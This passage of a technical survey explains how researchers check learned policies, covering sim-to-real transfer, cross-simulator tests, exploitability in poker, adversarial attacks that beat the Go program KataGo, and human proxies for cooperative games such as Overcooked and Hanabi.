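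Guarantees for randomisation hold only under certain conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that a policy's total loss, compared with the best possible policy in the real environment, can grow more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, and that it includes the real environment. Muratore, Gienger and Peters compute an upper limit on how much a policy loses when it moves to a new world, and stop training when this limit is low enough. The limit holds only for worlds drawn from the same ranges as those used in training.

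Varying parameters such as friction doesn't correct an idealised model of a motor, so a real machine can lie outside every range that the simulator covers. The Klask team first trained policies with idealised motors and randomised physics, and these failed immediately on the real machine because they sent commands that the motors couldn't carry out. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, describe the same experience with a four-legged robot in 2018, when randomisation worked only after the researchers had improved their model of the motors.

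### Learning the error from data

If a simulator's equations have the wrong form, researchers can replace the faulty part with a model learned from recordings. The Klask team ran the machine for 12.5 minutes, moving the strikers in circles, diagonals and straight sweeps, and logged the commanded and actual speeds 50 times a second. It then trained a small neural network to predict the next speed from the last ten steps. The network had a typical error of 0.013 metres per second and captured the motors' delay and limits without hand-written equations. Policies trained in the simulator with this network worked on the real machine without further training, even when the team turned randomisation off.

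A learned correction can be no better than the recordings it is trained on. The team recorded commands of up to 0.7 metres per second and capped the policy's commands at 0.4, which kept them within the range of the network's training data. But the network models only the motors, and the physics engine still calculates how the ball bounces off the striker. On the real board, the policy scored consistently against opponents that stood still or moved at random, but against people its shots missed by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres.

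Other teams learn a correction to the simulator's predictions instead of a whole component. He and Xu describe ASAP, a system that compares a humanoid robot's real movements with the simulated ones, learns how to adjust the simulated actions to make up the difference, and then continues training the policy. Corrections from real flights also helped a simulator-trained drone beat human racing champions in 2023. Teams often combine several remedies, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. He and Xu also graded the evidence for 185 claims of transfer in robot learning. They found only 15 that both isolated what had been transferred and reported how much the results varied, and they found no independent replications.

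### Testing in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a second simulator with a different physics engine is much cheaper than testing it on a robot, and researchers now do it routinely. The value of this test depends on how independent the two simulators' errors are. In the earlier example, the policy that ranked first of 20 had a simulated win rate of 59.3% but a real one of 50%. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the policy will average 50% in the second, which removes the bias from choosing it for its high score in the first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will average 54.7%. If both simulators use the same wrong ball mass or leave out the same effect, they may agree and both be wrong.

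The same policy can perform very differently in different physics engines. Lei and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated humanoid robot copy 14 recorded human movements. They trained each policy in one of three simulators, then tested it in all three and in a fourth, MuJoCo. An attempt failed if the robot's body was on average more than half a metre from the recording.

| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
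|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy looks nearly perfect in its own simulator. Policies transfer poorly between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, even though NVIDIA makes both. Testing in a second simulator may not settle which policy is better. In MuJoCo, the IsaacGym policy beats the IsaacSim policy 50% to 4%, but in Genesis it loses 23% to 60%.

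These tests left out randomisation, but adding it did not always help. For one movement, which the team calls "Kobe", policies trained with randomisation in IsaacGym and in IsaacSim each succeeded in only 10% of MuJoCo trials. A policy trained in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at once succeeded in every trial. Across all 14 movements, training in the three simulators together gave a 56% success rate in MuJoCo, not far above the 50% from IsaacGym alone. The team then trained policies in several simulators, this time with randomisation, and ran them on a real humanoid, where all of them worked. Since none failed, the trial can't show whether a low score in MuJoCo would have predicted failure on the robot.

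Testing in a second simulator can also tell robust policies from fragile ones. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) rebuilt a test in which a robot takes objects from a person's hand, changing only the physics engine. An earlier method fell below 20% success, often missing the object entirely. The paper's own method also did worse but stayed well ahead. These results are easier to interpret than those Kim (2026) reports in *ROBOGATE*, where the tasks and scenes changed along with the simulator. A version of NVIDIA's robot-control model GR00T succeeded in 97.65% of its tasks in MuJoCo and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in Isaac Sim. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the physics may have had little to do with it.

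Success in a second simulator is harder to interpret than failure. In *GBC* (2025), researchers trained a humanoid in Isaac Sim, saw it work in MuJoCo, and took this as a sign of "strong potential for sim-to-real deployment". The result shows that the policy doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one engine, but the real robot may differ from both. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) offers a better reason to trust MuJoCo, namely that its contact settings are stricter and, in the researchers' experience, closer to real hardware. They also made the test harder by pushing the simulated robot. It got up from every starting pose when undisturbed, but it recovered less than a quarter of the time from lying or sitting under pushes of more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms.

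Two simulators can differ enough that researchers use one as a substitute for reality. *SimEX* (2026) used an independently written simulator in place of a real robot because repeating the robot's adaptation to a new world many times was impractical on hardware. Methods that relied on tools prepared in the first simulator began with a success rate near zero in the second.

A second simulator is most useful after someone has checked it against the real machine. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) trained policies in IsaacLab because it is fast and flexible, and used a MuJoCo model of the robot for validation. The MuJoCo model had already been tuned with extensive measurements, and policies trained in it had worked reliably on the robot, so a pass in MuJoCo was backed by real results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for such a check on every substitute for physical testing. The check has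 to cover the kind of movement being evaluated, because a model that is accurate for walking may still be wrong about hitting a ball.

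## Checking the opponents in competitive games

Programs for chess, Go and poker train on the exact rules, so only the sim-to-human gap remains. Researchers can try to narrow it by simulating people more accurately. In some games they can also compute an upper limit on how much the program would lose to any opponent, which is a stronger check because it covers people nobody thought to simulate.

### A limit on losses to anyone

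The limit applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which for any finite game of this kind gives

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ) = v

Here σ and τ are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and u(σ, τ) is the first player's average winnings. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Both orders give the same number v, the value of the game. The first player therefore has a strategy that earns at least v on average, even against an opponent who knows it in advance. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

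*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this:

expl(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

It follows that u(σ, τ) ≥ v − expl(σ) for every opponent strategy τ, including those of a beginner and of a champion who has studied the program for years. If exploitability is close to zero, nobody can beat the program by more than a tiny amount on average.

In rock-paper-scissors where the loser pays the winner 1, both players have the same options, so v is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

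- An opponent who always plays paper wins 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round.
- One who always plays rock wins 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.
- One who always plays scissors wins 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

No mix of these replies does better than the best single one, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3. A policy that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the first policy averages 0.2 per round and the even one averages 0. A simulator with only that opponent would wrongly rank the more exploitable policy higher.

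### A poker game that is almost solved

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 319 trillion situations in which a player must make a decision. Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed Cepheus, a near-perfect strategy for the game, and describe their method in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper.

The algorithm makes two copies of a strategy play each other. For each option in each situation, it keeps a running total of the *regret*, which is how much better the player would have done by choosing that option every time. On the next pass, it plays the options in proportion to their totals, resetting any negative total to zero. When both copies have little regret left, neither can gain much by switching strategies, so the pair is close to an equilibrium. The computation took 1,579 passes and 68.5 days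 on 200 computers.

Cepheus learned through self-play, like AlphaZero, but every training pass covered the whole game, including situations that sensible players rarely reach. The team could also calculate the best possible counter-strategy, which would beat Cepheus by an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

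To decide whether the exploitability was small enough, the team imagined an opponent who uses the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. At an exploitability of 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand, this opponent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The team set its threshold there and called the game "essentially weakly solved". This supports a claim about every human opponent without any games against people.

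Bowling and colleagues also compared Cepheus with earlier programs. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loses to its best counter-strategy | Loses to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – |

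A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because the two compulsory bets average three-quarters of a big blind. Hyperborean 2009 could lose more than half that much to the right opponent, though it lost only 18.9 to Cepheus. It did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was much more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which made the strategy more detailed but removed any guarantee about the whole. Polaris 2008 narrowly won a match against professional players despite an exploitability of 235. A strategy can therefore do well against strong opponents, human or not, and still have a large weakness that none of them attacked.

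### What the guarantee leaves out

Low exploitability limits losses, but it doesn't promise wins. In rock-paper-scissors, the even policy breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a policy that always plays paper wins every round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula for what an equilibrium strategy can forfeit against a fixed opponent σ_opp:

g*(σ_opp) = max_σ u(σ, σ_opp) − v

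For the opponent who always plays rock, this is 1 per round.

In poker the equilibrium player does profit, because many human mistakes lose money even to an opponent who doesn't try to exploit them. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus, which won 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the team sorted the regular visitors by skill, Cepheus still won 87 thousandths per hand against the best fifth. These winnings had to be measured, because Cepheus was guaranteed only not to lose by much.

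Designers can give up some safety in exchange for larger wins. One method, the restricted Nash response, solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow a model of its habits with probability p and plays freely otherwise. If the model predicts rock every time and p is one half, the solution is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. On average, this earns 0.67 per round if the model is right and loses at most 0.33 if it is wrong. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) has the same aim and trains a poker agent partly against hand-made opponents with obvious faults, such as betting too aggressively. A simulated win rate against weak opponents may therefore come from a policy that its designers deliberately made easier to beat.

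The guarantee also fails with more than two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 each. If all three choose at random, they break even on average and none can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, pays 2 half the time and so loses 1 per round on average. In games where players share interests, a policy can do perfectly with one partner and badly with another, so a limit on its losses against an opponent isn't relevant.

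Finally, the guarantee covers only the game as programmed. A zero-exploitability policy for simulated table tennis would be safe against every opponent who obeyed the simulated physics. Exploitability can't be calculated in Mohan's tennis simulator, because it represents the opponent as a skill number and gives them no choice of actions.

### Why a high rating can hide a weakness

Go has around 10^172 possible positions, far too many for the exact calculation that Bowling and colleagues used. Developers of Go programs usually report ratings instead. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a number and predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will win a share

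1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their games. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. The ratings come from results within a pool of players, and a single number per player assumes that the pool has a consistent order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often.

This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and can fail in Go. In the table below, the 97% win rate is rounded from an experiment on the Go program KataGo that the next part describes. The other win rates are invented but plausible. The attacker is a policy trained only to beat KataGo, and it plays badly against ordinary opponents.

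| Win rate of row against column | KataGo | Amateur | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | – | 99% | 3% |
| Amateur | 1% | – | 90% |
| Attacker | 97% | 10% | – |

Elo would rate KataGo about 800 points above the amateur and the amateur about 380 points above the attacker. From those two results, it would predict that KataGo beats the attacker 99.9% of the time, but KataGo actually wins 3% of their games.

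The ranking also depends on who is in the pool. If each player meets the other two equally often, the attacker wins 53.5% of its games, KataGo 51% and the amateur 45.5%. If eight more amateurs of the same strength join, KataGo averages 89%, each amateur 49% and the attacker 19%, although no player's skill has changed. A pool containing only versions of KataGo would not reveal the problem.

Exploitability doesn't depend on the pool in this way. If the players alternate colours, two perfect players would each win half the games, so KataGo's 3% win rate against the attacker means its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Someone who could choose a player from the table before each game would be safest choosing KataGo 29% of the time, the amateur 35% and the attacker 36%. That mixture wins half its games against each of the three, though a fourth player might still beat it.

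By autumn 2026, the KataGo project had used more than two million games to rate its networks, but it warns on its training site that the ratings "might still be mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets". The project rates each network against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects among them, but this can't reveal a strategy that none of them plays.

The KataGo experiments are strong evidence against relying on cycles to disappear at high levels of play. Researchers once had some reason to expect that they would, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues also argued in a 2020 paper that players of real games such as Go can be ranked more consistently as they improve.

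### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo learned the game through self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to defeat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

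The researchers froze KataGo and trained an attacker program against it. The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but couldn't see the network's weights. An attacker that lost every game would learn little, so the researchers started it against an older, weaker KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

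The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It held one corner and left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules in use, territory containing stray stones did not count for KataGo, so the attacker won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

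The team then barred KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team repeated the training against this defended version, which produced an attacker with a different strategy. The new attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

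KataGo becomes stronger with more *visits*, the number of positions it examines before each move. The ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which the team estimates is already much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker examined only 600 positions per move, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet it reached a rank of only about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

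A person could exploit the weakness too, so it matters for claims about human opponents. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a customised KataGo that the team had not helped build. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and he beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The claim that KataGo beats any human was therefore false, although almost any human who didn't know the trick would have lost.

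### Defences that stop only the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from hand-made positions that contain the ring. The old attacker won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move.

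Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others, and new attackers beat all three. In one of the other two, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes distant parts of the board together, in case the ring worked because the original network judged groups by local detail.

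| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
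| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will recapture, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The other successful attacks are all variants of the ring, and human players easily handle their differences in size and shape.

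Training a defender against a fixed attack took little computing, and by the end of each round the defender usually beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. New attacks also became harder to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But a defender's record against attackers it had already met was a poor guide to how it would do against the next one.

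In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, KataGo's developer offers an explanation. Rings vary enormously in their size, the space inside them and the stones around them. They are rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over. The contrast with Cepheus matters most here, because its algorithm visited every situation on every pass.

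KataGo's developers released their first official transformer networks in July 2026 and moved the main training run to them over the following weeks. These networks are stronger than all earlier KataGo networks, but the published attacks predate them. The new design may still have the weakness, since the vision transformer also lost.

### Training an attacker as a test

The same procedure can test any policy in a competitive game. The tester freezes the policy with the settings the claim refers to, including the amount of look-ahead, and trains an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. Choosing the highest-rated policy does not replace this test. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers took the highest-rated policies for the fighting game Street Fighter and trained an attacker against each one until the attacker stopped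 improving. The attacker won about 94% of the time even against a policy from league training, which uses a varied population of opponents to make policies harder to exploit.

An attacker can win simply because it is a better player, so the tester should also play it against ordinary opponents. If it loses to weak players, as the ring attacker did, it has found a specific flaw. A person should then try to reproduce the winning strategy by hand to find out whether human opponents could use it. When a sport is modeled in an approximate simulator, the attacker may also win by exploiting the simulated physics, as the seekers that surfed on boxes did. Its wins would then reveal an error in the simulator instead of a tactical weakness.

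Testers can also train attackers against versions of an agent from several stages of the same training run. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, using separate attackers for each position in the bidding order because the order may affect how easily a player can be exploited. Attackers earned about 1.0 per round on average against Solly after 10,000 training steps, and less against later versions. This suggests that Solly was becoming harder to beat, but its weaknesses may instead have become too subtle for these attackers, which used DQN, a fairly old algorithm.

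A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because training can get stuck on a poor strategy even when a good one exists. In the nine-round experiment, three of the attackers did badly against the defenders they had trained on, so those defenders looked robust. The final attacker then beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. Similarly, the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits stalled at 4% against more look-ahead, but the last attacker in the series beat the same defender 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. Someone who had run only the first of these attacks could have concluded that extra look-ahead solved the problem.

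Successful attacks can also leave flaws undiscovered. KataGo's developer notes that an attacker tends to settle on the first one or two weaknesses that work and has little reason to look for more, so repairing those doesn't show whether others remain. Heavy use by skilled people isn't a reliable way to find flaws either. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

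A failed attack is more informative when testers report how much computing the attackers used compared with the policy's own training, how many attackers started from different points, and how much look-ahead the policy had. In Go, starting from an early, unfinished attacker led to the gift attack, while starting from a finished one led back to the ring. If several attackers from varied starts failed with a budget like the one that defeated KataGo, 14% of the computing used to train it, that would be moderately good evidence that a casual opponent won't find a winning trick by chance. It would still be much weaker evidence than the figure for Cepheus, which also covers opponents that no one has trained.

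## Checking simulated partners and models of human play

Exploitability doesn't help evaluate a policy when two players share a score. Unlike a weak opponent in a competitive game, a weak partner makes a cooperative game harder, and a policy that plans for a perfect partner can do very badly with an ordinary one.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two small games in which a policy moves left or right and then a person does the same. In the competitive game, the policy goes right, where it gets 3 points if the person plays the best reply and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the policy goes left because that branch contains the best shared result, 8 points. If the person then makes a mistake, both players get 1, the lowest score.

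### Private conventions

Partners can also fail without either making a mistake. Suppose two cooks work in a ring-shaped kitchen and each must choose which way to walk round it. If they choose the same direction, they score 10. Otherwise they collide and score 0. A policy trained in self-play will settle on one direction by chance. The table shows average scores for two such policies and for one that tosses a coin.

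| Partner | Clockwise policy | Anticlockwise policy | Coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Policies from other training runs, half going each way | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A person who goes clockwise 80% of the time | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The anticlockwise policy scores perfectly in self-play but does worse with this person than a coin flip would. More self-play games can't reveal the problem, because the clockwise policy also scores perfectly.

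The middle row shows *cross-play*, which tests a policy with or against policies it did not train with. Here it reveals the private convention. Real games have many such conventions. If a game had ten independent choices like this one, two training runs would agree on all ten in only about one of every 1,024 pairings.

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited supply of hints, each of which points out the cards of one colour or one number. Teams therefore give hints extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams that mixed agents from separate training runs scored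 only slightly above zero out of a possible 25.

Cross-play can still mislead if the partners all come from the same algorithm. If some quirk of the algorithm sends every run anticlockwise, the cross-play score is 10 but the score with the person is still 2. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports a similar case in Hanabi. Agents trained with IPPO, a standard self-play method, averaged 24.5 with copies of themselves but 15.6 with agents from other runs. A modified version of IPPO raised the second average to 24.4. But with a *human proxy*, a model fitted to records of human play and used in place of people, the ordinary agents scored 13.6 and the modified ones 11.6. The modification made the runs' conventions more alike but no closer to human ones.

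### Overcooked with real partners

Much of the evidence about human partners comes from a simplified version of the kitchen video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built to study coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns both of them 20 points. The team used five kitchens, one of them a ring. They trained one agent by self-play, another in a population of three agents that learned by playing with each other, and another with a model of human play as its partner.

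In simulation, the test partner was a second human model, fitted to different games from the first. The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with this human model they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did far better.

The team then recruited 60 people online and assigned each of them one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model beat both other agents in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population agent), but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect the lead was smaller because people adapt. In one kitchen the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area, and people learned to keep out of its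 way. The human model couldn't adapt in this way, so the simulation underestimated the self-play agent.

The simulated and human results are not fully comparable. The team left out 41 games, including many in which people ignored the task and got in the agent's way to test it. With those games included, the lead over self-play is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The team also improved its training settings after the human study and updated only the simulated results, so the two sets of scores come from slightly different agents.

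Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained better partners without human games, using a method they call fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to play with all 96 while they stayed fixed. Partners from different runs have different conventions, and the untrained and half-trained ones make mistakes like those a beginner might make.

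The unfinished partners turned out to matter most. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per simulated game:

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with a larger pool of partners also helped, but the gains became small. When paired with the proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with a pool built from 4 self-play agents, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

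The team then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Fictitious co-play delivered significantly more soups than self-play, population training or training with a human model, and the version without unfinished partners did much worse. Training with a human model also beat self-play. These comparisons went in the same direction as they had with the proxy, which is good evidence that a proxy can detect large differences between training methods.

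Other studies have also found that agents work better with people after training with varied partners. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people scored higher with an agent trained with varied simulated behaviour than with a self-play agent in every kitchen except the one where the two cooks work in separate rooms.

A varied pool of training partners can still leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes and a person who wants to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but none of them preferred tomatoes. Similarly, in *OvercookedV2* (2025), researchers left plates on several counters while playing with published Overcooked agents, including one that had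 trained with a human model. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could do every step needed to make more soup.

### Building a human proxy

Researchers usually build a proxy by *behavioural cloning*, in which they record people's games and train a network to predict each move from what the player could see. For each recorded move, the network's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that move. The penalty is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. To play, the clone picks its most likely move or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

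Carroll and colleagues split the 12 to 17 recorded games for each kitchen into two halves and fitted a clone to each half, one for training agents and the other for testing them. Without this split, an agent could earn a high score by adapting to the quirks of its test partner.

The most ambitious attempt at a standard proxy is for Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players share a body of strategies known as the H-group conventions. Clones of these games played badly, so the team improved them by self-play while penalising them for drifting away from human play. The training minimises

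(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the ordinary self-play loss and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the proxy gives every move the same probability as the clone and grows as they differ. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the clone holds the proxy back.

| | Two-player clones | Two-player proxies | Three-player clones | Three-player proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
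| Average score in self-play | 19–20 | 23 | 5–7 | 21 |
| Games scoring zero | 11–18% | 0.1% or less | 66–76% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Human moves predicted correctly | 66–71% | 63% | about 51% | 43–44% |

The proxies play much better than the clones but are slightly worse at predicting what a person will do. The team accepted this trade-off and checked the proxies in other ways. The proxies played well with the clones, which suggests that they had kept the human conventions. They also gave hints on 45–48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% for people in the two-player records.

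The team keeps the proxies on its own server to prevent developers from fitting their agents to them. Developers receive 3,079 human games to learn from, register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. Off-belief learning led the first two-player results with an average of 21.0. It uses no human data and is designed to avoid private conventions. Fictitious co-play, which had done well in Overcooked, scored 14.0, and an agent trained to imitate the small public dataset scored 2.1. The proxies averaged 22.8 when playing together.

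All these checks compare the proxies with recorded human games or with clones trained on those games. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be having people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

### Where proxies go wrong

A clone learns only from positions that people reached. A two-player Hanabi game in the public dataset lasts about 65 turns, so if 1% of a clone's moves are ones people wouldn't make, 48% of games would contain at least one. The clones failed so often because one such move can lead to a position unlike any in the records, where more errors are likely, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. In Overcooked, clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

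A policy under test can cause the same trouble by playing in ways that people don't. High prediction accuracy on human games is weak evidence that a model of human play will be accurate against such a policy, because those games don't contain the positions the policy creates. Table-tennis researchers face the same problem when they model human strokes.

Clones also average over players. In the ring-shaped kitchen, suppose that half of all people always walk clockwise and the other half anticlockwise. A clone without memory, fitted to everyone's games, will choose each direction half the time. A policy that watches its partner's first lap and then follows would do almost perfectly with any real person, but it would average 5 with the clone, no better than picking a direction at random. The Hanabi proxies partly avoid this because their networks use the history of the game so far.

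A single average can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played Hanabi with strangers who might be human or AI agents. The agents did better overall than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. But their advantage came mostly from games with less experienced players, and experts did better than the agents when paired with other experts. The groups were small, so this is only a trend, but a proxy fitted to a mixture of players could not have shown it.

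Fitting a proxy to more games may not fix its subtler errors. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tested clones of human Hanabi play trained on datasets of several sizes, up to about 20,000 games. The clones learned the conventions that people share with trained agents, but not the behaviour specific to people. For example, they played cards without a hint, as people do, but not in the same situations. The paper tested only plain cloning, so the 2025 proxies, with their larger dataset and extra training, may do better.

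Most proxies don't change from one game to the next, whereas people learn a partner's habits and may lose patience with that partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, note that models fitted to games between people probably miss what happens when a player stops trusting an AI partner. Using language models as proxies doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used small open models in place of people in a repeated game where each player chooses whether to cooperate. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, but most of the models either cooperated a great deal in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed.

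### Do scores with stand-ins predict results with people?

A policy's score with a proxy for human players depends on which proxy the tester chose. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested Hanabi policies with two bots, one from the 2025 challenge and another called Will-Hanabi. Off-belief learning averaged 19.7 with the first and 5.2 with the second. Policies from the language model Claude Sonnet 5, in a setting based on the H-group conventions, averaged 13.5 and 12.8. The ranking reversed when the bot changed, but neither result shows which policy people would do better with.

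People may also judge a partner by something other than the score. In the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the agent trained with a human model, but they clearly preferred the latter (p = 0.003).

In a 2021 experiment by Siu's group, 29 people played three games of Hanabi with each of two partners, a learned agent designed for cross-play and a bot that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred the bot and said they trusted and understood it more. One participant scored a total of 70 with the learned agent and 35 with the bot, and still strongly preferred the bot.

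The group's 2025 study was a broader test of whether the scores AI agents get when playing with each other predict people's opinions of them. Each of 241 people played with two of eight agents and rated their teamwork. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with those ratings, excluding an agent that moved at random. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

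| Measure of the agent | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with other runs of the same algorithm | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score with other algorithms | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Score with human partners | 0.20 |

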